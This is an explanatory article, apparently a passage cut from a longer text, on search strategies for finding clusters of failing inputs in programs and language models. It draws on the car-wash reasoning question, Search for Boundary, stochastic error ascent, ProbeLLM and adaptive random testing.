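# Finding More Failing Inputs After the First: Search Strategies for Clusters of Model Errors

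## What a single failing input can and cannot tell a tester

Testing a program or a machine-learning model means running it on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. When an output is wrong, the tester has one example of a failure and can run only a limited number of further tests. Software engineers have studied for decades how to choose those tests. Researchers who evaluate image classifiers and language models now face the same choice, with inputs that are much harder to measure than numbers.

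One example is a question that spread across social media in February 2026. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model ten times. Five models always answered "drive", 15 sometimes did and 33 never did. The wrong answers used the same argument, that the distance is short, so walking saves fuel.

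Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in all six phrasings of the question, even though the car has to be there to be washed. A tester could next change the distance to 60 metres, replace the car wash with a petrol station, or ask about medicine instead. Which of these tests is worth running depends on what kind of error the tester thinks this is, and one failure is not enough to determine that.

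### The basic terms

The *target model* is the model or program under test, here Qwen3-8B. The *verifier*, which software testers call an oracle, is whatever determines whether an output is a failure. It can be a reference answer, a program, a person or another model. A *failing input* is a test input whose output the verifier rejects. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes and checks test questions for language models, represents failure as a function of the input that equals 1 if the verifier rejects the answer and 0 if it accepts it.

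A language model can give different answers to the same input. GPT-5 got the car-wash question right in seven of ten identical calls, so one call can miss a failure or catch a rare one. The text around the question is also part of the input, so a record of the question alone is incomplete. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the 100-metre version correctly in 20 of 20 trials when the surrounding prompt held only a short reasoning scheme. It did so in six of 20 trials when the same scheme was part of one longer prompt, and in none of 20 with another. The verifier can also be wrong. When Wunderlich put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, 71.5% gave the right answer, "drive", so one randomly chosen person acting as verifier would pass the wrong answer more than one time in four.

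The *failure rate* is the share of all possible inputs in a stated domain that fail. If the domain holds *d* inputs and *m* of them fail, the rate is *m/d*. One failing input shows that the rate is at least 1/*d*, which is close to zero for the space of all English questions. The *yield* of a search is the share of the tests it runs that fail. When Huang and colleagues started their search from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B failed 86% of the generated tests. This figure, which they call an error rate, is a yield. Because the search was looking for questions the model would get wrong, the figure is weak evidence of how often the model errs on ordinary exam questions.

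A *failure region* is a connected part of the input space in which inputs fail. Li and colleagues traced one by placing the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Averaged over phrasings, Qwen3-8B preferred "walk" at 10, 50 and 100 metres and first preferred "drive" at 200 metres. The larger Qwen3-32B preferred "walk" up to 1 kilometre and first preferred "drive" at 2 kilometres. Each model therefore has one unbroken stretch of failures along the distance axis, and the viral question falls inside it.

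A *failure mode* is a pattern of failure that many inputs share, ideally with one cause. Inputs in the same mode may be far apart, and a single region may contain failures with different causes.

### One failure, several candidate modes

The car-wash failure fits at least four patterns: a reaction to particular wording, a weakness on questions about cars, a habit of recommending walking whenever a place is near, or a failure to notice an unstated requirement. Li and colleagues call requirements like this one presence constraints, because an object has to be at the destination. Each pattern predicts a different set of further failures.

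All six phrasings failed, so an oddity in the wording of one sentence is unlikely to be the cause, although all six share the choice between walking and driving. Qwen3-8B also got four of six phrasings wrong when asked about filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away, and two of six when asked about replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. These failures support the other patterns as much as they support a weakness about cars, since both questions also put the destination close by and require the car to be there. A test that shares all of these features with the seed (the input from which a search starts) cannot show which one matters.

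A tester learns more by changing one thing at a time. The distance sweep keeps the topic and the requirement fixed and increases only the distance. The failure disappears at 200 metres, so closeness plays a part. But closeness cannot be the only cause, because walking is the right answer for a cup of coffee at the same short distance. The short distance leads to a wrong answer only when the model gives too little weight to the requirement.

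A wider test by the same group, with 142 questions and 14 models, shows that such failures are hard to assign to a single mode. Accuracy averaged 61.5% on presence constraints, against 81.7% to 93.3% on the other four kinds of hidden requirement. When the questions are grouped by misleading cue instead, accuracy was lowest for nearness, at 74.0%, against 83.3% to 91.2% for the other cues. These two weak spots partly overlap, because presence constraints occur in this question set only with cues of nearness or efficiency.

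### Block, strip and point patterns

Whether the neighbours of a failing input also fail is an old question in software testing. Chan and colleagues, in work from 1996, sorted the failing inputs of faulty programs into three patterns, which Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, illustrate with short fragments of code. In a block pattern the failing inputs fill one or a few compact areas. In a strip pattern they form a long, narrow band, and in a point pattern they lie scattered, singly or in tiny groups. This fragment, which takes two whole numbers X and Y, produces a strip:

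```
IF (Y <= 0)          /* should be: IF (Y <= 1) */
    Z = X - 2Y
ELSE
    Z = X + 2Y
OUTPUT Z
```

The programmer wrote 0 instead of 1 in the condition, so the faulty and correct conditions disagree only when Y equals 1. In that case, the program adds 2 when it should subtract 2. It therefore fails on every input with Y = 1, whatever X is, and on no other input.

The block example computes X instead of 2X when X and Y are both between 1 and 9. The point example subtracts Y instead of adding it when X and Y are both multiples of 4. If X and Y each run from 0 to 99, there are 10,000 inputs, and a reader can count the failures by hand. The last column of the table shows how many of the eight inputs around one failing input also fail.

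| Pattern | Failing inputs | Failure rate | Failing input examined | Failing neighbours, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 81 | 0.81% | X = 5, Y = 5 | 8 |
| Strip | 100 | 1% | X = 50, Y = 1 | 2 |
| Point | 600 | 6% | X = 48, Y = 48 | 0 |

Searching next to a known failure finds nothing in the program with the highest failure rate. The multiples of 4 follow a rule, and a tester who guessed it could find all 600 failures, but distance from a known failure would not reveal it. In the strip, steps along the line keep failing, while steps across it pass at once. A tester with a single failing input cannot tell which of the three cases applies, because the input looks the same in all of them.

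Chan and colleagues held that blocks and strips are more common than points, and several studies of real programs support this. Bishop, in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, gives experimental and theoretical evidence for contiguous failure regions, which he calls "blob" defects. But these results are about programs, where a fault is a faulty line of code and the inputs are mostly numbers. A language model has no such line. Qwen3-8B's failures form an unbroken range along the distance axis, yet on the tyre question two phrasings fail and four pass, so the same model's failures can look like a block in one direction and scattered points in another.

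### What counts as near

A *neighbourhood* is the set of inputs close to a seed under a stated distance or a stated set of edits. For numeric inputs testers normally use Euclidean distance: subtract the two inputs coordinate by coordinate, square the differences, add them and take the square root. For inputs *a* and *b* with *n* coordinates,

dist(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²).

Even this involves a choice, since measuring one coordinate in metres instead of kilometres changes which inputs are nearest.

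Testers can't subtract one sentence from another to measure the distance between them, so they usually define nearness between texts by edits. An edit can be a paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the meaning, or a swap of a name, number or object, which keeps nearly all the words but may change the meaning entirely. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions using the second kind of edit, with a median difference of two tokens (words or pieces of words). In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp reverses the right answer, because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch. A tester who generates such a neighbour has to work out its reference answer again, because if the answer has changed, copying the old one would count a correct reply as a failure.

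Such a neighbour can also fail for the opposite reason. Claude Opus 4.6 took the hidden requirement into account in essentially every trial where it applied, but in 18% of trials where the edit had removed it, the model still chose the action that only the requirement would justify. The two questions are almost identical by edit distance, but missing a requirement and imposing one that does not exist are different failure modes.

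The other common measure uses *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes for a text or an image. Similar items get similar lists, so the distance between lists stands in for difference in content, and a tester can find neighbours that share no words. What counts as similar depends on what was embedded. Huang and colleagues point out that embeddings of the question alone tend to group failures by subject, so different errors about the same subject end up together. They therefore had a language model describe how each answer went wrong, and embedded this description together with the question. The car-wash question might then land near other questions where the model overlooked a requirement, and not only near other questions about cars. This depends on the description being right, and the description is itself a guess about the failure mode.

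All three ideas also apply to images. Distance can be measured pixel by pixel, but shifting a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixel values without a viewer noticing. Edits include rotating the picture, dimming it or replacing the background. Image embeddings place pictures with similar content close together, but may not capture the small detail that caused the error.

### Three answers and two aims

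What to run next has three main answers.

The tester can search close to the known failure by keeping the car wash and slightly changing the distance or the phrasing. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of search for programs. It starts from a single failing input and moves outwards until it reaches the edge of the failure region.

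The tester can choose inputs far from those already tested, since a nearby input will probably give the same result. The best-known form of this strategy in software testing is adaptive random testing, which spreads random tests evenly over the input domain (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2023, *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*).

The tester can also describe the failure in words, such as "overlooks that an object must be at the destination", and write new tests that fit the description. These tests may differ from the original failing input in topic and wording. If the model passes them, the description was wrong or too broad.

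In software, the near and far searches both start from the observation that failing inputs lie together and so do passing ones. They differ largely in whether the tester wants to find many failing inputs or many distinct failure modes. A search can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, a thousand small variations on the car-wash question could have a yield near 100% but reveal only one failure mode. Software testers noticed this early. *The identification of software failure regions* (1990), a thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, proposes working out the region of inputs that triggers each detected fault, partly to spot tests that are redundant but don't look it.

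A collection with fewer failures can form more clusters. Huang and colleagues, the ProbeLLM group, clustered failures of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by embedding. Failures from existing benchmarks formed two clusters averaging 114 failures each, or about 228 in total, while those from ProbeLLM formed 11 clusters averaging 13.55, or about 149 in total. A cluster is only a candidate for a failure mode, and 11 clusters need not mean 11 causes, but ranking the collections by total failures would put the benchmark collection first, although the ProbeLLM collection has more than five times as many clusters.

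Their paper also gives a formula that rewards both aims. If a search has found *K* modes, with *n*ₖ failing inputs in mode *k*, its value is

U = min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + … + min(n_K, m),

where *m* is now a cap on how many failures count for any one mode. With a cap of 5, a hundred car-wash failures in one mode are worth 5, and twenty failures spread evenly over four modes are worth 20. The authors use the formula as a guide for designing the search and do not optimise it directly. The cap has to come from the tester's purpose. Someone who wants to show that a failure recurs may need only a handful of examples. Someone who wants to retrain the model needs more, though not without limit: when Huang and colleagues trained two models on failures that ProbeLLM had found, accuracy on error-prone questions rose up to about 150 to 200 examples, after which the gains shrank and at larger sizes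 slipped back slightly. They suspect that redundant failures had begun to pull the training towards narrow patterns.

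## The case for searching close to a known failure

Failing inputs are rare in most programs, so nearly every input a tester draws at random will pass. If the failing inputs are clustered, the tester can find more of them by searching near the first failure. How much this helps depends on how tightly they are clustered.

### A grid with 100 failing cells

Suppose a program takes two whole numbers, each from 1 to 100, as input, giving a grid of 10,000 possible pairs. It fails only on a 10 by 10 block of pairs away from the edge of the grid. A random test has a 1% chance of landing in that block.

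Now suppose the tester already has one failing input, equally likely to be any cell of the block, and moves one cell up, down, left or right at random. In each direction, the step leaves the block only if it starts from one of the ten cells along that side. A step from any of the other 90 cells stays inside the block, so the tester finds another failure 90% of the time.

The advantage comes entirely from how the failing cells are arranged. If the same 100 failing cells are scattered at random, a neighbour of a failing cell has a 0.99% chance of failing too (99 other failures among the 9,999 remaining cells), which is no better than a random draw. If they form a strip one cell wide and 100 cells long, the chance is about 50%, because only half the possible steps from a failing cell stay on the strip.

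A tester who tests every untried neighbour of every failing cell finds the whole block in 139 tests, which cover the 99 remaining failures and the 40 passing cells that border them, a yield of 71%. The same number of random tests would find one or two failures. But the tester first needs a failing cell, which takes 100 random tests on average. After the 139 tests, the search has no untried neighbours left, and its results don't show whether the program has a second block elsewhere.

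The yield also depends on step length. A jump of five cells in one direction stays inside the block half the time, and a jump of ten never does. Short steps have a high yield, but their results are easy to predict, so the tester learns little from each one about how far the failure extends.

### Finding the edge of a region

For the programmer repairing the fault, knowing that the program fails in the block spanning rows 31 to 40 and columns 56 to 65 is more useful than having all 100 failing inputs. To find these limits, the tester should run tests near the edge of the block. Search for Boundary, which Huang and colleagues published in 2020, does this for programs with numeric inputs.

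The search starts from one failing input, a direction and a step length. The tester moves one step in that direction and runs the program on the new input. If it also fails, the tester takes another step of the same length. If it passes, the search has left the failing region, so the tester halves the step and turns back. Once a backward step reaches a failing input, the tester halves the step again and turns forwards.

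Suppose the program takes one input and fails on every value from 0 to 10. The first known failure is 3, and the step length is 4.

| Test | Input | Result | What the tester does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | fails | moves 4 forwards |
| 2 | 7 + 4 = 11 | passes | moves 2 back |
| 3 | 11 − 2 = 9 | fails | moves 1 forwards |
| 4 | 9 + 1 = 10 | fails | has reached the edge |

The tester doesn't know that 10 is the exact edge, so they would try 11 again and then smaller steps. Huang and colleagues stopped searching along each line after 20 tests in a row without a failure. Each passing test halves the step, so 20 in a row shrink it to less than a millionth of its length. The tester can therefore start with a large step, even one as long as the whole input domain, and use only a few extra tests.

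With more than one input, the tester needs more directions. The simplest version searches both ways along each axis, which gives 2*d* directions for *d* inputs. A second version adds a diagonal for each way of combining "up" and "down" across all the inputs, giving 2*d* + 2^*d* directions. That makes four or eight directions with two inputs, and eight or 24 with four. Both versions then search in the same directions from each boundary point they find, using each point as a seed only once. A third version always starts from the original failure. It generates several random directions and picks the one that points furthest away from those already used. The tester joins the outermost failing inputs to outline the estimated region.

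The method assumes that the tester has one failing input, that there is only one failure region, and that the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two failing inputs passes only through failing inputs. The first assumption doesn't limit the method, because the tester can use any extra failing inputs as seeds too.

The second assumption is harder to do without. Suppose the program above also fails from 14 to 20. A search that starts at 3 with a step of 12 lands on 15, finds a failure and continues, so the tester reports one region from 0 to 20 that includes the passing inputs in between. Huang and colleagues suggest running the search separately in each region, which works once the tester has a failure from each. If a region is not convex, such as an L-shaped one, the estimate fills in the notch and again includes passing inputs. Huang and colleagues leave that problem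 to later work.

In 504 simulated settings with two to four inputs, the estimated region covered less of the true one as the number of inputs rose and as the region became narrower. When the longest side was 100 times the shortest, the versions with fixed directions covered anything from all of the region to less than a tenth of it, depending on whether the region lined up with one of their directions. The version with varied directions was much less sensitive to this alignment. Results were better on six real numerical programs with planted faults. The hardest program takes four inputs, but only one affected whether it failed, and all three versions covered more than 80% of the region after finding 5,000 boundary points.

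Testing 5,000 boundary points with at least 20 runs each takes at least 100,000 runs. This hardly matters for a small numerical program, and the slowest version needed about 0.6 seconds, but it does matter for a language model when every answer costs money.

### Testing every neighbour instead

In *Evaluation of ADFD and ADFD+ techniques*, Ahmad and Oriol (2014) describe a more direct approach. Their tool ADFD (Automated Discovery of Failure Domain) finds a first failure by random testing, then tests every value in a set range around it, changing one input at a time. ADFD+ tests every combination of inputs within a set distance of the failure. On a two-input program with a block of 12 failing combinations, ADFD found four and ADFD+ found all 12.

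The advantage of a full scan over Search for Boundary is that it makes no assumption about the region's shape, so it finds notches, holes and isolated points within its range. But the tester has to choose the range without knowing how large the region is. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a range of 2 around a failure near the edge of a block takes 11 tests and finds four failures, while a range of 4 takes 51 tests and finds 12. They also object that a scan works only for whole numbers. The 2014 version did accept decimal inputs, but no scan can test every decimal value in a range.

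The range searched can also determine how far the failures appear to extend. In one Java class, a method failed for every negative whole number. ADFD reported failures from −18 to −1 and ADFD+ from −512 to −1, and only a person reading the code saw that the failures continued to the lowest number Java allows. Scanning that whole region would take about two billion runs, while repeatedly halving the interval would find the far end in a few dozen.

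Some of the more direct evidence that real failures have failing neighbours comes from Ahmad and Oriol, who ran their tools on 4,000 Java classes and found failures in 57. The failing values formed what they call a strip in 50 of those classes, points in two, a block in one, and a mixture in four.

Ahmad and Oriol defined a strip as 50 or more failing values in a row, whatever the shape. Since 47 of the 57 methods had only one input, "strip" here mostly means a long run of numbers. The tool also favoured extreme values, such as the largest and smallest integers, where they acknowledge long runs are more likely. It had only five seconds to find each first failure, and a random search that short is most likely to miss scattered failures, so the true share of point patterns may be higher.

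### From numbers to text

Search for Boundary depends on arithmetic that can't be done on text. A tester can go halfway from 7 to 11, but no sentence lies halfway between a question about a car wash and one about a petrol station. Averaging their embeddings would give a list of numbers, while the target model takes sentences as input. The number of directions is also a problem, because embeddings often have several hundred coordinates, and with 768 of them the version with diagonals would need about 10^231 directions. The search also treats a passing test as a sign that it has left the region, but with text, one paraphrase may pass and the next one fail, as happened with the flat-tyre question.

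The method does apply to text that contains a number. Qwen3-8B's answer to the car-wash question changed between 100 and 200 metres, so a halving search would try 150 next. But the search only shows where the answer changes as the distance varies, and it cannot find a different question that exposes the same flaw.

Retrieval avoids the first problem by finding neighbours instead of constructing them. The tester searches a large collection of existing texts for those whose embeddings are closest to a text on which the model failed.

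### Stochastic error ascent

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called stochastic error ascent (SEA), which finds facts that a language model gets wrong. SEA searches the paragraphs of English Wikipedia, 28.8 million of them across 7.1 million documents. GPT-4o reads a paragraph and writes 25 multiple-choice questions about it, including rephrased versions. The target model answers them without seeing the paragraph, and its error rate becomes the paragraph's score.

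The search starts with 40 paragraphs drawn at random from 13 broad Wikipedia categories. If the model gets more than half the questions on a paragraph wrong, that paragraph becomes a *source error*, SEA's version of a seed. Song and colleagues then remove it from the collection so the search cannot return to it.

For each source error, the program looks for similar paragraphs in two stages, because comparing every seed with 28.8 million paragraphs would be slow. It first compares the seed with the abstracts of all the documents and keeps the 50 closest documents. Then it compares the seed with the paragraphs inside those documents and keeps the 50 closest paragraphs. Closeness here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*,

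cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program pools the paragraphs retrieved for all the seeds and draws 40 of them at random as the next batch. The generator writes new questions, the target model answers them, and the worst paragraphs become new source errors. Twenty rounds use 800 paragraphs and 20,000 questions.

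Some seeds lead to no further errors, because a model may fail on one paragraph but answer questions on all the similar ones correctly. To detect this, the program keeps a graph with an arrow from each source error to the later errors it led to. A seed's descendants are all the paragraphs reachable from it by following the arrows. Its *cumulative error* is the average error rate of its descendants, and the program drops any seed whose cumulative error falls below 0.5.

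The published definition has a gap. The graph contains only source errors, which all have error rates above 0.5, so an average over descendants can never fall below 0.5. Read literally, the rule could remove only seeds with no descendants. Pruning changed the results when Song and colleagues tested it, so the program either removes only those seeds or also counts retrieved paragraphs on which the model did well.

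The SEA experiments covered eight models, including GPT-4o, o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, all released in 2024 or January 2025. In the GPT-4o search, writing the 20,000 questions cost about $33 and answering them cost about $8.

### What SEA's comparisons measure

The most informative experiment is the ablation, in which Song and colleagues removed parts of the method and reran it on four of the models. One version skipped pruning, and the other skipped pruning and also replaced retrieval with random paragraphs from all of Wikipedia. The error rate over all questions asked so far climbed from round to round with retrieval but barely rose with random paragraphs. After a few rounds, retrieval with pruning had a higher error rate than retrieval without it.

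Everything else stayed the same, including the generator and the method for judging answers, so the difference comes from choosing paragraphs near earlier failures. These models, at least, are more likely to fail on a paragraph near an earlier failure than on a random one.

Neighbouring questions may fail together because they involve something a particular model never learned, or because they are so obscure that any model would get them wrong. Song and colleagues tested each model on the failing questions found for the others. Most models did well on the questions found for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that those failures are specific to those two models. Most struggled with the questions found for DeepSeek-V3, which seem more likely to be hard for models in general.

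Similarity to earlier failures seems to help find the right part of the collection, but not the particular paragraphs that will fail. In a further experiment, researchers used 4,402 paragraphs that SEA had retrieved for GPT-4o to train BERT, a small language model, to predict from a paragraph's text whether GPT-4o would get most of its questions wrong. The smaller version of BERT was right 66% of the time on unseen paragraphs, and the larger one 68%. The search had already picked these paragraphs for their similarity to earlier failures, so BERT had to separate the ones that fail from close neighbours that don't, and it did this poorly.

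The comparison with other methods is harder to interpret. One of them, AutoBencher (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model to propose topics, write questions with the help of Wikipedia articles, and then propose harder topics based on the scores. On the same number of questions, SEA had an average error rate of 0.38 and AutoBencher 0.30, which is the source of the claim that SEA finds 26.7% more errors. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-V3, at 0.42 against 0.26.

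But the two searches had different tasks. AutoBencher wrote a single set of 2,000 questions for all eight models, while SEA searched separately for each model and could adapt to that model's weaknesses. AutoBencher also optimises a score that combines difficulty with how far the models' results spread apart and how much their ranking differs from that on existing benchmarks. It keeps only topics that matter to the user, such as those whose Wikipedia pages have enough readers. SEA has no such restriction. It includes a question about which art space showed a particular work by Clare Kenny in 2019, and a wrong answer to that counts as much as any other.

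Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors on average as Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), at 1/599 of the cost per error. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) developed ACD in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* to map what a model can and cannot do. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to ACD's lack of an outside source of knowledge, which limits its questions to the generator's own knowledge.

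Errors were counted in different units for the two methods, which explains at least part of the ratio. SEA's count is of source errors, meaning paragraphs, while ACD's is of failed tasks. An ACD task is a whole family of exercises, such as applying several changes to a sentence in order, and the generator discards a proposal if it is too close to an earlier one. In a run of 5,000 proposals for GPT-4o, only 1,330 passed this filter. ACD also records successes, so much of its budget goes to tasks the model can do. The ratio therefore compares a method that discards near-duplicates with one that looks for them. If the model fails on ten paragraphs listing artists' exhibitions, SEA can count ten errors where ACD might count one.

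That example is close to what SEA found. Song and colleagues picked five failed questions at random from the GPT-4o results. Three were about artists' exhibitions, one was about a painting in a museum, and one was about the year someone received a doctorate. Five questions are a small sample, but the group also started the search from fully random paragraphs, without the 13 categories, and sorted the failures of six models into ten topics. Six of those topics were about sport.

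This is what SEA's objective asks for. The search tries to find the set of paragraphs *S* that maximises

T(S) = wrong answers to questions from S / all questions from S,

within a fixed budget. Nothing in the formula depends on how the failures differ from one another. A set of 800 paragraphs about baseball seasons with an error rate of 0.6 scores higher than 800 paragraphs spread over ten subjects with an error rate of 0.5. If each subject were one failure mode, then under ProbeLLM's formula, with a cap of five failures per mode, the first set would be worth 5 and the second 50.

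For the same reason, the error rate over the 20 rounds cannot show whether the search keeps finding anything new. The rate rose quickly and then levelled off, at which point new batches were failing about as often as old ones. Song and colleagues read this as a move from common failures to subtler and rarer ones, but a search that had settled on baseball would produce the same curve.

### Rare failures and the first seed

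In the grid, moving next to a known failure raised the chance of finding another from 1% to 90%. The measured gains for language models are much smaller, partly because a tester's ordinary questions already expose failures more often. A search can raise the failure rate up to 100-fold if it starts at 1%, but only about 3.3-fold if it starts at 30%, as it did for AutoBencher.

Searching nearby therefore has the most potential when failures are rare, but that is also when the first one is hardest to find. If one paragraph in ten would count as a source error, the chance that SEA's opening batch of 40 contains none is 1.5%. If only one in 100 would, the chance is 67%. Without a source error, the published procedure has nothing to base its retrieval on, and the tester would have to keep drawing random batches until one contained a failure. This problem grows as models improve, and Song and colleagues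 acknowledge that their results depend on the initial set.

Work from 2026 still uses earlier failures to guide the search but relies less on plain similarity. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) applies this approach to assistants that answer questions about meetings. Agents built on language models write the questions, an evaluator judges the answers, and the agents use its verdicts to choose what to ask next. This search found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random questioning. That figure is easier to trust than SEA's 40.7 because both sides of the comparison count failures per question. Like SEA's figure, though, it measures yield rather than how many failure modes the search found.

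*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) deals with prompts that fail only some of the time. If a prompt fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* independent runs is (1 − p)^N. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten runs, so many prompts that look safe after a short test are not. The paper proposes using the short test to learn which kinds of prompt tend to fail, ranking the apparently safe ones by their wording, meaning and relation to other prompts, and using the remaining runs on those ranked highest. The neighbours of a known failure are then prompts the tester has already run, which are worth running again because similar prompts failed. This works only if the tendency to fail has what the paper calls "recoverable structure in prompt space".

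ProbeLLM, by Huang and colleagues, also searches around known failures, but it uses only part of its budget for this and the rest to look for failures elsewhere.

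## The case for searching far from known failures

Once a model has failed on nine variations of the car-wash question, its developers learn very little from a tenth failure. They already know the problem exists, and a repair that handles nine variations will probably handle the tenth. A first failure on a different kind of question, such as one about the dose of a medicine, may reveal a problem they didn't know about. This is the best argument for testing far from known failures, and it can hold even when distant tests fail much less often. If nearby tests fail nine times in ten and distant ones once in 20, then 20 nearby tests give on average 18 more examples of a known failure mode, while 20 distant tests give one failure, which may be the first example of an unknown mode.

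Software testers developed their best-known far search for the narrower purpose of finding the first failure in a program that had passed every earlier test.

### Adaptive random testing

The method is adaptive random testing. The tester runs one random input. If it passes, the tester draws several random candidates for the next test, usually ten, and measures how far each one is from its nearest earlier test. The tester runs the candidate for which this distance is largest and throws the others away. In symbols, the next test is the candidate *c* with the largest value of

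min dist(c, e), taken over all earlier tests *e*.

Suppose a program takes one number between 0 and 1, the inputs 0.2 and 0.7 have passed, and the tester draws three candidates.

| Candidate | Distance to 0.2 | Distance to 0.7 | Distance to nearest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The tester runs 0.98. If it passes, it joins the list of earlier tests, and the next round starts with new candidates.

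*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) justifies this rule with a premise it shares with local search, that passing inputs lie together just as failing ones do. An input next to a pass will therefore probably pass too. But a pass is a much weaker clue than a failure. In the earlier grid with 100 failing cells, a neighbour of a failing cell fails 90% of the time, while a neighbour of a passing cell fails about 0.1% of the time. Testing a random cell instead of the passing cell's neighbour raises the chance of a failure only to about 1%. The benefit builds up slowly, as the tester collects more passes to avoid.

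In the first experiments on adaptive random testing, researchers planted errors in 12 published numerical programs and counted the tests needed to find a failure. The count was usually 30% to 50% lower than with random testing. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) lists reductions of 34% to 52% for nine of the programs, and of 11%, 2% and 1% for the other three.

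### Why the saving stops at about half

Researchers tried many other ways of spreading tests out, but the savings topped out at around 50%. Chen and Merkel (2008) explain why in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*. Even a tester who knows the exact size, shape and orientation of the failure region, but not its location, cannot cut the expected number of tests to the first failure below half of what random testing needs.

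The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single region with failure rate θ. Since the region could be anywhere, any one test has a chance θ of landing in it. After *n* tests the chance of having hit it is therefore at most *n*θ, and it reaches that value only if no two tests could hit the same region. The chance that the tester is still searching is at least 1 − *n*θ. Adding up these chances for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the smallest possible average number of tests:

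1 + (1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ) + … = (1/θ + 1)/2.

Random testing needs 1/θ tests on average to find a failure, where θ is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, that is 100 tests, compared with a minimum average of 50.5. A tester who knows that the failing inputs form a 10 by 10 block in a 100 by 100 grid can reach this minimum by testing every tenth cell of every tenth row in random order, because exactly one of those 100 cells must lie in the block.

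One of the 12 programs exceeded the limit, with a saving of 52%. This is possible because the limit is an average over all the places where the region could be. In a real program the region has one fixed position, which may happen to suit the method.

Chen and colleagues conclude that adaptive random testing is already close to the best possible result, and that any larger improvement must come from information about where the failures are. A known failing input is that kind of information. A tester who wants more failures should therefore use it, and the theorem gives no reason to search away from it.

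The original method has no rule for what to do after a failure. Its list of earlier tests contains only passes, and the search usually stops at the first failure. Of the 131 papers in the survey with experiments or simulations, 73% measured the number of tests to the first failure, and only one measured how many failures a set of tests would find. Critics of this second measure point out that more failures need not mean more distinct faults. So two decades of results show that spreading tests out finds a first failure sooner, but they provide little evidence about whether it finds a second failure mode.

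A tester can extend the method by adding known failures to the list of inputs to avoid. The search then finds fewer failures, but each one is more likely to belong to a new failure mode.

### The dispute over cost

The sharpest criticism of the method came from Arcuri and Briand (2011), who tested it in *Adaptive random testing* on 3,727 faulty versions of small programs, using nearly ten trillion test cases. They objected that earlier studies counted tests but ignored the time spent calculating distances. On a standard exercise program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures in a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. With a fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure.

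The number of distance calculations grows quickly because the tester compares every candidate with every earlier test. With ten candidates per test, 1,000 tests need about 5 million calculations and 100,000 tests need about 50 billion.

Their other objection, that earlier studies relied on "unreasonably high failure rates", matters because a search for common failures ends before the distance calculations take much time. Rarer failures require more tests, and the number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of tests. If the method achieves the full 50% reduction in tests, with ten candidates per test, it saves time only when one run of the program takes longer than about 2.5/θ distance calculations, where θ is the failure rate. That is 250 calculations at a failure rate of 1%, but 2.5 million at a rate of one in a million. The survey by Huang and colleagues supports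 the objection, since only one of the 70 papers that simulated failures used a rate as low as one in 100,000.

Bertrand Meyer, whose group had built a version of the method for object-oriented programs, replied the same year in *Testing insights* (Meyer, 2011). He accepted that total time is what matters. His group had reported that its version needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long on average to find the first fault. But he objected to how Arcuri and Briand had made their faulty programs. They used a tool that automatically plants errors, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and Meyer doubted that such errors resemble the logical mistakes real programmers make.

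Huang and colleagues reran the same 3,727 programs for their 2023 paper on making the method more efficient. They set aside 2,157 that failed on more than 1% of inputs, along with others that never failed or ran too long, which left 740. Of these, 731 came from just four original programs. The earlier researchers, who had criticised others for unrealistic failures, therefore drew most of their own hard cases from a narrow base. This is another reason for caution, although it doesn't weaken their point about computing time.

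Most replies to Arcuri and Briand have tried to speed up the distance calculations. *KDFC-ART* (Mao, Zhan and colleagues) stores earlier tests in a tree that repeatedly splits the input space in two. Suppose one split is at x = 6, and the program is looking for the earlier test nearest to the candidate (2.5, 2). It has already found one at (4, 3), which is 1.8 away. Everything beyond the split is at least 3.5 away, so the program can skip that side. *VPP-ART* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the space into rings around chosen points. The 2023 method uses hashing, which puts nearby inputs into the same bucket with high probability, so the program only has to compare a candidate with the tests in a few buckets.

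All three groups report using much less computation than the original method, with similar success at finding failures. Outperforming random testing is a harder standard to meet, and the 2023 simulations include that comparison too. The table compares the faster method with random testing by the number of tests needed to find a first failure. Each row covers 21 settings, which combine three failure patterns with seven failure rates.

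| Number of inputs | Faster method better | No clear difference | Random testing better |
|---|---|---|---|
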